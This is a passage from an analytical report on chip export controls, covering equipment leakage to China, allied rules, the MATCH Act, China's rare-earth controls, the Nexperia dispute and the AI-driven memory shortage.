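| Equipment from the EU alone | +139% |
| Equipment from Singapore alone | +94% |
| Equipment from Japan alone | +65% |
| Equipment from Taiwan alone | −37.7% |

Equipment exports rose by about $11.45 billion a year compared with the average before the controls. South Korea and Malaysia showed no significant change. Taiwan's chip exports to China also fell, by 25.8%, which Bonnet and colleagues attributed to its chip industry's close ties to American companies.

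The estimates have wide margins of error. The standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 38% to 100% for the rise in foreign equipment sales. For American chip exports, the range runs from a fall of 39% to almost no change. The economists also converted each effect into an equivalent tax or subsidy by dividing it by 5, a standard value for how strongly trade responds to cost. The fall in American chip exports was equivalent to the effect of an export tax of about 4%, and the rise in foreign equipment sales to that of a subsidy of about 13%. The economists warned that companies may react differently to licensing delays and uncertainty than to a tax.

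The largest doubt concerns Chinese demand. The method assumes that, without the controls, sales of restricted products to China would have moved in line with the comparison groups. But the Chinese government was paying for new chip factories during the same years, which may have raised demand for these machines. Sales of restricted and unrestricted products had followed similar paths before the controls, which supports the assumption but does not rule out a later jump in demand. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand within each broader family of products, the estimated rise fell from 66% to about 37% but remained statistically significant.

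The data also put all kinds of chipmaking machines in a single category, so they cannot distinguish tools for advanced chips from tools for old ones. The economists could measure only the net effect on allied sales, which the foreign direct product rule and American lobbying would have reduced and Chinese buyers looking for new suppliers would have increased. Their data cover only the first two years after the October 2022 rule.

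### Backfilling or stockpiling

The form of leakage that American toolmakers worry about most is backfilling, in which foreign suppliers take over sales that a control forbids to domestic ones. The trade data provide little evidence of it, because American equipment exports to China did not fall measurably. The 95% range for the change runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of nearly 50%. American firms may have lost sales of advanced tools and made up for them by selling more tools for older chips. BIS also granted many licences, and CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* quotes observers who complained that it was handing them out "like they're candy".

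ASML's extra sales probably explain much of the European increase, but they cannot be backfilling in this sense, because no American company makes comparable lithography machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Chinese companies accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. China's share of the company's total net sales was 29.1% in 2025, according to Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, and 19% in the first nine months of 2026. The earlier figures leave out ASML's service income, so they are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

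Backfilling is more plausible for Japan. Tokyo Electron makes the same kinds of machine as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so a Chinese factory that lost an American supplier could turn to it. Singapore's increase is harder to interpret because it is a trading hub as well as a producer, so some of the machines may have come from elsewhere. Equipment exports from the six exporters to South-East Asia also rose, by about half as much as those to China. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but Bonnet and colleagues did not trace individual shipments.

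The timing of foreign equipment exports to China suggests that stockpiling contributed to their growth. These exports rose by 28% after the October 2022 controls and by 74% after those of November 2023, but the increase became strong only about eight months after a control took effect. By mid-2023, Chinese buyers knew that Japan and the Netherlands were preparing their own restrictions. China's total equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier. CSIS described a "shopping spree" by Chinese chipmakers in the long gap before the allied rules took full effect.

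Stockpiling ahead of the 2023 rules cannot explain all of China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, ASML's older type, up from less than half that number at the end of 2023. More than half of them therefore arrived after the first Dutch restrictions on DUV machines. Chinese firms were expanding with the models they could still buy, and may have been hurrying in case those were restricted too.

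Stockpiling by China seems to explain more of the rise than the replacement of American sales does, but this is a judgement from indirect evidence, because Bonnet and colleagues did not estimate the split. The split matters because stockpiling should end once buyers have what they need, while replacement sales can continue for as long as the allied rules are looser than the American ones. The share of ASML's sales going to China has fallen, which is consistent with stockpiling coming to an end, although strong demand elsewhere would also have reduced the share.

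### What export controls cost American suppliers

Export controls also cost the companies that have to stop selling. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measures these losses using additions of Chinese organisations to BIS's restricted lists. It covers American suppliers in all industries, most of them in electronics and industrial machinery. The restrictions it studies apply to named customers, and it does not measure the effect of the October 2022 equipment rule.

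The economists collected 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes from the lists and used a commercial database of supply relationships to find their suppliers. Their stock-market analysis covered 156 American suppliers and 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS listed one of their customers. They measured each supplier's abnormal return, the part of its share price movement that the wider market and a few standard risk factors do not explain.

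The suppliers' shares lost 2.5% on average by 20 days after the announcement, or $857 million for the average company and about $130 billion for all 156. The total covers more than a decade of events and reflects what investors expected the companies to lose, not money they had already lost. Company accounts also show that the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% compared with similar exporters to China. Banks lent them less, but their investment did not fall significantly.

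The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries in the three years after a listing. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and they began at least 60% fewer new ones. One likely reason is that an American exporter can be liable if an unlisted customer passes goods on to a listed one. The listed Chinese companies did find new suppliers at home, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue.

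CSIS looked at a different outcome, research spending, and found no harm. Its study covered the 30 companies that were in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of leading chip companies, in September 2024. It used the companies' earnings calls to identify those affected by the 2022 controls, then compared research spending in the two years before and after. Affected companies increased their spending by 68%, compared with 27% for the others. For the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, affected and unaffected companies both increased research spending by about 30%, and patent filings grew by 21% at affected companies, compared with 12% at the others.

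CSIS did not conclude that the controls had helped. The companies affected in 2022 mostly sold advanced chips and tools, and these companies also gained most from the AI boom. Governments were also promising the industry large subsidies. The choice of companies may also make the result look better than it was, because an index of leading firms in 2024 leaves out any that had done badly enough to drop off it.

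The two studies can be reconciled. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant fall in investment, and most of the events they studied came before the AI boom. In the simple market model, a control costs an exporter little when other customers are waiting, but a lot otherwise. American suppliers could absorb the loss of Chinese customers after 2022 because demand elsewhere was strong, but they might not be able to in a slump.

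A supplier's own losses may be the wrong measure of whether export controls succeed. In CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a critic of Macchiavelli, one of the New York Fed study's four economists, agreed that controls reduce American profits but argued that the greater danger is foreign competitors selling China what American firms cannot. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) suggests the possible scale for chips by modeling a complete break in semiconductor trade with China. In the model, American firms lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms together gain $62 billion.

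### Japan and the Netherlands follow

In June 2023 the Netherlands required licences for more of ASML's machines, including its best DUV models, under an article of EU law that lets member states restrict exports on public security grounds. Japan required licences for 23 types of equipment that year under its 1949 foreign trade act. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of some ASML machines that the United States had been controlling under its own rules.

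These rules were narrower than the American ones. Neither set named China, and neither government had an equivalent of the Entity List that covered Chinese chipmakers. The rules also did not apply abroad in the way American rules do, so companies could in principle keep trading with China through foreign subsidiaries, as CSIS noted in late 2023.

The most important gap in the controls was older DUV machines. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made without EUV machines. SMIC still uses DUV machines to make Huawei's AI processors, including the Ascend 950. It prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and expensive. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80%. An analyst at the broker Bernstein said that Chinese chipmakers "are not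 able to shrink any more" with their present tools.

Servicing is another gap in the controls. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and software updates, and engineers can improve a machine's output years after its sale. The October 2022 rule restricts such work by ASML's American staff at advanced Chinese factories, but not by its other staff. Spare parts are hard to police because they are small. Chinese buyers have labelled precision components as scrap to get them through customs. Before October 2022 they also obtained American parts through foreign partners without a licence, and BIS responded by widening the foreign direct product rule.

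The Western allies coordinated such controls more closely during the Cold War, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its controls covered transistors by the mid-1950s, and its members used common lists aimed at the Soviet bloc, so American companies and their main foreign rivals faced similar limits. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, does not target a common adversary. Restoring a body like CoCom would be harder for chipmaking equipment than it was for early electronics, because allied governments would be asking their companies to give up much more in sales. The US military and NASA bought most of the first integrated circuits, while China was the source of 40% of ASML's equipment sales in 2024.

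### The MATCH Act

Members of the US Congress have tried to force the allies to go further. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would give the US government 150 days to negotiate matching restrictions with allies, with a possible 90-day extension. If talks failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own restrictions on certain foreign-made equipment. The bill covers immersion DUV machines, including the models SMIC uses. It would also require licences for repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese factories, and officials would normally refuse those licences.

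Supporters say the bill would stop Chinese factories from using allied machines to make AI chips and would treat American and foreign toolmakers alike. It would close the gaps in servicing and older lithography that the 2023 rules left open.

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed," the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. Local suppliers' share of equipment sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps Western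 and Japanese toolmakers ahead.

The bill could affect buyers outside the dispute too. China uses the same DUV machines to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are common in cars and consumer electronics. If Chinese factories could not expand, these chips would become scarcer for everyone. Memory buyers were also counting on new Chinese production to bring down high prices. The effect would depend on how quickly factories elsewhere could add capacity.

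In late 2026 the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Three Republican House committee chairmen called for this on 12 November, and on 25 November a spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the sponsors, said she expected it to happen. Congress had not decided by early December.

### Did the equipment controls hold?

The controls kept part of their effect. Chinese factories can make advanced chips only at high cost and in limited numbers, but much of this is due to the Dutch ban on EUV sales, which dates from 2019. Bonnet and colleagues found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production after the US controls, although their figures do not separate advanced chips from older ones. Allied sales would have weakened the American rule even without a supply shock, so they are not by themselves evidence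 that the controls were poorly isolated from such shocks. The buying rush is better evidence, because buyers expecting new rules made several years of purchases early, and those machines will keep working after the orders stop.

Because of the controls, American suppliers lost customers and Taiwanese companies sold less to China. European and Japanese toolmakers gained sales, which the MATCH Act might now take away. China also retaliated, for example by requiring export licences in July 2023 for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

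BIS extended the 2022 rule to more equipment in October 2023 and revised its definition of advanced chip production in December 2024 and again in January 2025. SMIC's unexpected progress was one reason for the 2023 revision, according to Bonnet and colleagues. That progress counts as a shock, but it pushed BIS to tighten the rule, whereas a slump in sales would have given American toolmakers a reason to ask for a looser one.

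## The 2025 affiliates rule, China's rare-earth controls and Nexperia

A government may give up a control that hurts its target if the target can retaliate in another area. China depends on foreign chipmaking machines, but it refines most of the world's rare-earth metals and produces almost all of its raw gallium. Beijing restricted exports of materials like these from December 2024, as its trade dispute with Washington widened from chips to tariffs. In November 2025 the United States suspended the affiliates rule, an export control it had issued six weeks earlier.

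### From the gallium ban to the affiliates rule

On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS issued its HBM restrictions and Entity List additions, China's commerce ministry retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as industrial diamond to the United States. It also tightened its checks on American buyers of graphite and barred sales of any dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to the American military. *China Suspends Export Controls*, a summary by the American law firm Pillsbury, adds that the ministry threatened to hold foreign companies accountable if they passed Chinese materials on to American buyers.

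In February 2025 the ministry began requiring licences for exports of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium to any country. On 4 April, days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it did the same for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and high-performance magnets depend on small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium. The April rule covered the metals, their compounds and the magnets, but not electronic products containing the magnets.

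The affiliates rule followed on 29 September 2025. Until then, Entity List restrictions applied only to the names on the list, so a listed company could buy through a legally separate subsidiary. Under the new rule, a foreign company automatically faced the same restrictions if listed parties owned at least 50% of it. Stakes held by different listed parties are added together. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies with 30% and 20%, which together meet the threshold. The rule counts only ownership, so a company whose board a listed party controls can fall outside the rule if listed parties own less than half of it.

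Exporters could no longer rely on checking a customer's name against the government's lists. If a seller knew that a listed party owned part of a customer but not how much, it had to find out or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). If a customer's listed owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied, including the foreign direct product rule if any owner was subject to it.

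Ten days later, on 9 October, China announced its broadest controls yet, on rare earths, batteries, industrial diamonds and the technology for making magnets.

### How much of each material China produces

The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports the US Geological Survey's estimates for 2025, which cover the minerals in the December 2024 notice. The rare-earth figures come from *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), an article on the news website Freedom Bunker, and are less reliable.

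| Material | China's share |
|---|---|
| Gallium (primary, low purity) | 99% of world production |
| Natural graphite | About 80% of world production |
| Antimony | 36% of mined output |
| Germanium | Largest producer and exporter, share not given |
| Refined rare earths | 91% |
| Rare-earth magnets | 94% |

The controls' effect on prices and shipments is harder to establish than who produces what. The simple market model gives some idea of where a ban on one country would hurt. Miners outside China produce 64% of the world's antimony, so American buyers could probably replace much of the Chinese supply at a higher price, unless the ore has to go to China for refining. Producers outside China make only 1% of primary gallium, so American buyers would have to rely on stocks, recycled metal or resellers willing to ignore Beijing's warning.

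A licence requirement for every destination closes off that last route, because a reseller abroad can get no more than Beijing allows. It also harms China more, since its exporters may lose customers everywhere. In the earlier numerical example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, the product would lose about 10% of its output if 36% of an input disappeared, and 89% if 94% disappeared. China therefore has far more power over magnets than over antimony until buyers have time to adapt.

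### How the October 2025 rules copied the American ones

The most ambitious of the October rules applied to trade between foreign countries. Under China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a Japanese company might have needed a Chinese licence to send a motor to the Netherlands. According to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* (2025), Beijing had never before used its export controls in this way. A foreign exporter needed a licence in any of these cases:

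- China had produced the listed rare earths, magnets or other materials that the company was re-exporting.
- The company was exporting foreign-made magnets, parts containing those magnets or certain coating materials, and Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value.
- A foreign factory had made the item with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet production or recycling.

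The last of these tests works like the US foreign direct product rule, with Chinese rare-earth technology in place of American chip technology. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) also points to Chinese versions of the American rules on foreign goods with domestic content and on majority-owned affiliates.

| | United States | China, October 2025 |
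|---|---|---|
| Goods made abroad with domestic technology | Foreign direct product rule | Goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Foreign goods with domestic content | Certain chipmaking equipment with any US-origin circuits | Listed goods with 0.1% or more Chinese rare earths by value |
| Subsidiaries | Companies that listed parties own by 50% or more | Companies that listed parties own by 50% or more |
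| Advanced chips | Licences for Chinese production of logic at 16 nm or below and flash at 128 layers or more | Case-by-case review for logic at 14 nm or below and memory at 256 layers or more |
| Domestic know-how | Licences for Americans who support advanced chip production in China | Licences for technology used in foreign rare-earth production |

The rules affected chip factories through two main inputs, magnets and sputtering targets. The magnets drive the motors that precisely position wafers in chipmaking machines. Sputtering targets are blocks of metal that a machine bombards with ions, knocking off atoms that coat the wafer. The Chinese list covered targets containing any of the seven rare earths from April. Another October notice would have required licences for diamond wire saws and grinding wheels, which factories use to slice and thin wafers.

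The 0.1% threshold mattered more for parts than for whole machines. A $100 million machine would need to contain $100,000 of the listed Chinese rare earths to reach it, while a $500 motor would need only 50 cents' worth. Most licence applications would therefore have come from the many suppliers that send parts to toolmakers. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* cites an unnamed source familiar with ASML who expected disruption and said the company was lobbying the Dutch and American governments.

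It was less clear whether a finished chip needed a licence. The ministry's list contained magnets, parts and targets but no chips, but the model declaration that exporters had to pass on to their customers covered any product built from listed goods if the rare earths made up more than 0.1% of its value. The Asia Business Daily, in *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*, expected the rule to affect South Korean chipmakers' main products. SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025) reports that the ministry's spokesperson said the rules were limited in scope and promised to make licensing easier.

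Case-by-case review would have given Beijing discretion over supplies to the companies that make advanced chips and the machines used to produce them. It could have approved most applications in quiet times and delayed applications during a dispute, as BIS can.

China also tried to prevent other countries from building substitutes. One notice covered furnaces, presses and chemicals for processing rare earths. Another restricted Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet making and recycling, including when it was shared through teaching, joint research or employment. Dominance in refining that rests on low production costs may not last if competitors can buy the same equipment and hire the same engineers. The United States had taken the same approach with chips, restricting chipmaking machines and the work of American engineers as well as processors.

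### The Busan truce

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Beijing suspended the October controls for a year from 7 November and the US-specific minerals ban from 9 November. The two tests for goods made abroad were due to start on 1 December, so they never took effect.

The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. It also dropped a threatened 100% tariff, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). China agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, buy more soybeans and let the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia resume exports from its Chinese plants.

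The White House claimed more in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). It said that China would issue general licences for American users and their suppliers, and called this the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls imposed since 2023. General licences could make trade much easier, but China kept its licensing system. The February and April 2025 rules stayed in force, as did the ban on sales to the American military.

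Both governments also arranged for their suspended rules to return. The US suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) included instructions to restore the affiliates rule on 10 November 2026 without a new rule from BIS. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two countries had extended the truce to 10 January 2027. BIS issued a matching extension on 5 November, four days before its suspension was due to end.

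Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension and did not say whether it would change the rule before bringing it back. On 9 November, China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, it extended its pause on the minerals ban.

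| Measure | Began | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
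| China's October 2025 controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The truce was under strain by then. China had warned of countermeasures against the latest US chip rule, and on 25 November the US announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. Trump and Xi were due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA (2026) that Beijing had extended the suspension of its US-specific restrictions but had not dismantled its export-control system.

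### Nexperia and the limits of acting alone

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as transistors, for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and grew out of Philips's semiconductor division. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). Nexperia's factories in Hamburg and Manchester produce wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut them into chips, then package and test them. About 70% of shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

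BIS had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. That listing did not cover Nexperia, but the affiliates rule did, because Wingtech owned all of it. The Dutch government tried to get an exemption from Washington.

On 30 September 2025, the day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He acted on signs that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could block or reverse company decisions, but normal production could continue, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

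Members of Nexperia's own board had separately complained about Zhang to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. On 7 October the court's Enterprise Chamber, which handles company disputes, suspended him and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. The Dutch government said it had no part in this decision. The court later found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" (*Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). It seems likely that the court meant the affiliates rule, in which case an American measure against Chinese companies helped cause a crisis at a European one.

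#### China's block and the carmakers

China stopped exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants on 4 October, more than a week before the Dutch government made its order public. Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen later stopped sending wafers to China, saying the Chinese unit had not paid for them. The two stoppages cut off Nexperia's European wafer production from its main packaging plant, in Dongguan.

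Carmakers in several countries warned that they were running low on chips. Honda had to shut a Mexican factory that makes its HR-V crossover, according to AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025). A transistor is a tiny share of a car's cost, but a carmaker cannot leave it out, so this is the low-elasticity case in the earlier model. The shortage probably reached factories faster than a shortage of an expensive part would have, because companies tend to watch their supplies of cheap parts less closely.

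Washington and Beijing settled the immediate problem through the Busan deal, which included China's promise to restore supply. The Dutch government said on 6 November that the two countries had informed it of the agreement (Dutch government, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025*, 2025). China eased its block in early November. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, which he described as a constructive step after talks with Beijing (Dutch government, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

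The Netherlands could control Nexperia's headquarters but had no authority over the Dongguan plant, so by Farrell and Newman's test it lacked legal power over the part of the network that customers needed most. Karremans had issued the order to keep chips available in an emergency, but China's response cut off supply within a week. His defenders could answer that the company's European technology might otherwise have gone to China. Nobody can test that claim directly, although the court found its own reasons to doubt Zhang's management.

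#### Two companies in place of one

The court's measures stayed in place after the minister suspended his order, and Nexperia split in two, with one part run from Nijmegen and the other by its Chinese management. Jacobs, in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*, describes Chinese complaints about a $300 million plan to expand a Malaysian plant and a goal of sourcing 90% of production outside China by mid-2026.

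Nexperia's Chinese unit found domestic wafer suppliers. It announced in March 2026 that it was producing chips on 12-inch wafers, which yield 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as 8-inch wafers, and it began trial production over the summer. Its head told Yicai Global that the three main product lines would have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. The unit also cut some prices in August, while several competitors were raising theirs. If this manager's claims about his own company are right, the unit replaced most of what it had lost in little more than a year, though replacing a supplier of advanced processors would take much longer.

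In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about €1 billion, under China's law against foreign sanctions, as Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) reports. By August the court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company. Nexperia began proceedings in Amsterdam in November and claimed $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

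On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims in the Chinese case and not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with penalties of up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no effect in China. Each side now has a court that supports it but cannot enforce its orders in the other's country.

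Both sides have lost money. Wingtech's revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and it made a net loss of 623 million yuan, compared with a profit of 1.5 billion yuan a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Much of the revenue decline came from losing control of Nexperia. Nexperia has cut jobs and moved production to other countries, as IO+'s *Nexperia parent company risks (reputational) damage* (2026) describes.

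### Did retaliation force Washington to retreat?

The timing suggests that China's rare-earth controls led Washington to suspend the affiliates rule. BIS issued the rule on 29 September, China announced its controls on 9 October, and by the end of October Washington had agreed to the suspension. Crowell & Moring and Mondaq both describe it as being in exchange for China pausing its rare-earth controls. The Straits Times also reports that Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war. BIS did not identify any fault in the rule in its suspension notice.

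China also combined threats involving minerals, soybeans, Nexperia's exports and investigations of American chip companies. Clayton and colleagues identified combining threats as the source of a dominant country's power. The United States might have tolerated any one of these threats, but together they affected farmers, carmakers and chipmakers.

A less dramatic reading is that each government traded away measures it could do without. The affiliates rule was only six weeks old when the suspension began, and BIS estimated that suspending it for a year would mean just 245 fewer licence applications. The controls on foreign-made goods that China gave up had not yet taken effect. Its October 2024 regulation already gave it the power to impose them, and officials are unlikely to have drafted such detailed lists in ten days, so they may have been waiting for an occasion. China also kept the April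 licences and the military ban, while the United States kept its controls on chips and equipment.

The figure of 245 applications probably understates what Washington gave up. Many exporters would have stopped selling to a doubtful customer instead of applying for a licence, as the suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied did. A listed company can also set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS can add it to the list, and the rule closed that loophole. But the loophole had existed for years, and the administration had tolerated it until September 2025.

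Retaliation therefore seems to explain why Washington suspended the affiliates rule when it did. There is much less evidence that it made the United States abandon its wider chip policy, since none of the American commitments at Busan concerned the 2022 controls. BIS issued another chip rule days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, so the threat of new Chinese controls did not stop it. That threat may have kept officials from issuing other rules they considered, but outsiders cannot count those.

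China's leverage could also weaken. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would catch up in rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker called this too optimistic and said China was expected to dominate the supply chain until at least 2030. If that is closer to the truth, Beijing could repeat the threat each time the truce expires.

### Did the 2025 controls hold?

The affiliates rule was in effect for only six weeks. Since then, listed Chinese companies have again been able to buy through unlisted subsidiaries, although some exporters may still refuse to sell to them because the rule could return at short notice. China's April licensing requirement remains in force and lets Beijing decide which foreign buyers receive dysprosium and terbium. The Dutch order lasted seven weeks, but the court's separate measures kept Wingtech from regaining control of Nexperia.

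The harm spread well beyond the targets. Honda and other carmakers ran short of chips, though they had no part in the dispute. American exporters had to investigate who owned their customers, and lawyers advised them to keep doing so during the suspension. Wingtech, an intended target, suffered heavy losses, but a Dutch court and a Dutch minister imposed most of them for their own reasons.

Neither the affiliates rule nor China's October controls survived unchanged. Washington suspended the affiliates rule because of a foreign policy shock, which counts as a failure of isolation. China's threat to withhold materials led BIS to loosen a rule, which SMIC's progress in 2023 had not done. The truce left in place the older US chip and equipment controls, which mattered more to Washington.

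## The memory-chip shortage and the Korean factories in China

While Washington and Beijing traded controls on minerals and subsidiaries, an unplanned shortage was building because AI data centres wanted more memory chips than the world's factories could make. The shortage tested two American rules, the December 2024 restriction on selling HBM to China and the August 2025 decision to end the standing permission for Samsung and SK hynix to bring American machines to their Chinese factories. The HBM rule restricts supply only to China, but the August decision could have reduced memory supply worldwide.

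### Why AI demand made ordinary memory scarce

Computers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps data without power, so phones, PCs and data centres use it to store files. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, so every wafer that SK hynix, Samsung or Micron uses for HBM leaves one fewer for ordinary DRAM.

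A wafer also yields fewer usable bits as HBM than as ordinary memory. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* explains that each stack needs several large chips. Each chip also gives up some area to the vertical connections between layers, and one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 chips had a 97% chance of surviving assembly, 69% of stacks would work (0.97<sup>12</sup>), compared with 28% if the chance were 90%.

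AI data centres need ordinary memory too. While answering a question, a model stores intermediate results for all the text in the conversation, so longer conversations take up more DRAM. TrendForce expects companies to buy over 80% more data-centre flash storage in 2026, measured in bits, according to Financiarul's *Serverele AI împing în sus prețurile memoriilor*.

Memory makers could not catch up with demand quickly because they had cut back after a slump a few years earlier, and the plants they have since begun will not open in large numbers until about 2028. Contract prices for DRAM rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. TrendForce expects price growth to slow after the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

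| Quarter | Change in DRAM price from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | About +80% |
| Q3 2026 | About +40% |
| Q4 2026 | +10% to +15% (forecast) |
| Q1 2027 | +5% to +10% (forecast) |
| Q2 2027 | +3% to +8% (forecast) |
| Q3 2027 | 0% to +5% (forecast) |
| Q4 2027 | 0% to +5% (forecast) |

If these forecasts are right, DRAM will cost nearly three times as much at the end of 2026 as it did in the first quarter, and its price will rise another 8% to 31% during 2027. NAND prices have risen sevenfold since mid-2023, although prices then were close to the bottom of the slump.

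Forecasters disagree about when the shortage will end. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to start falling in early 2028, or in late 2027 if server makers cut their orders sharply. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in September that the market would be tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, and SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. Digitec's *Trendforce* points out that memory makers gain leverage in price negotiations when they predict a long shortage. The forecasts also cover different products, since TrendForce's is for ordinary DRAM and the makers' include HBM. Even so, falling prices in early 2028 would be hard to reconcile with Micron's forecast.

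### Who pays for the shortage

Large cloud companies have protected themselves with long contracts. Price ceilings in such contracts covered almost half of the DRAM bought in late 2026, according to Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*. As in the earlier model with contracts, the other buyers absorb more of the shock. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over two to three quarters. Since TrendForce expects total output to grow, the expected drop is probably in shipments to low-priority customers.

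Makers of phones and PCs are among those customers. Phone makers have been using up memory they bought at lower prices, and the cost of replacing it is already changing their production plans. Some PC makers are fitting smaller drives in cheaper models. They are also buying DRAM early, which adds to the shortage, because they expect an even tighter market in 2027. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) describes consumer electronics firms as increasingly unable to absorb the higher costs.

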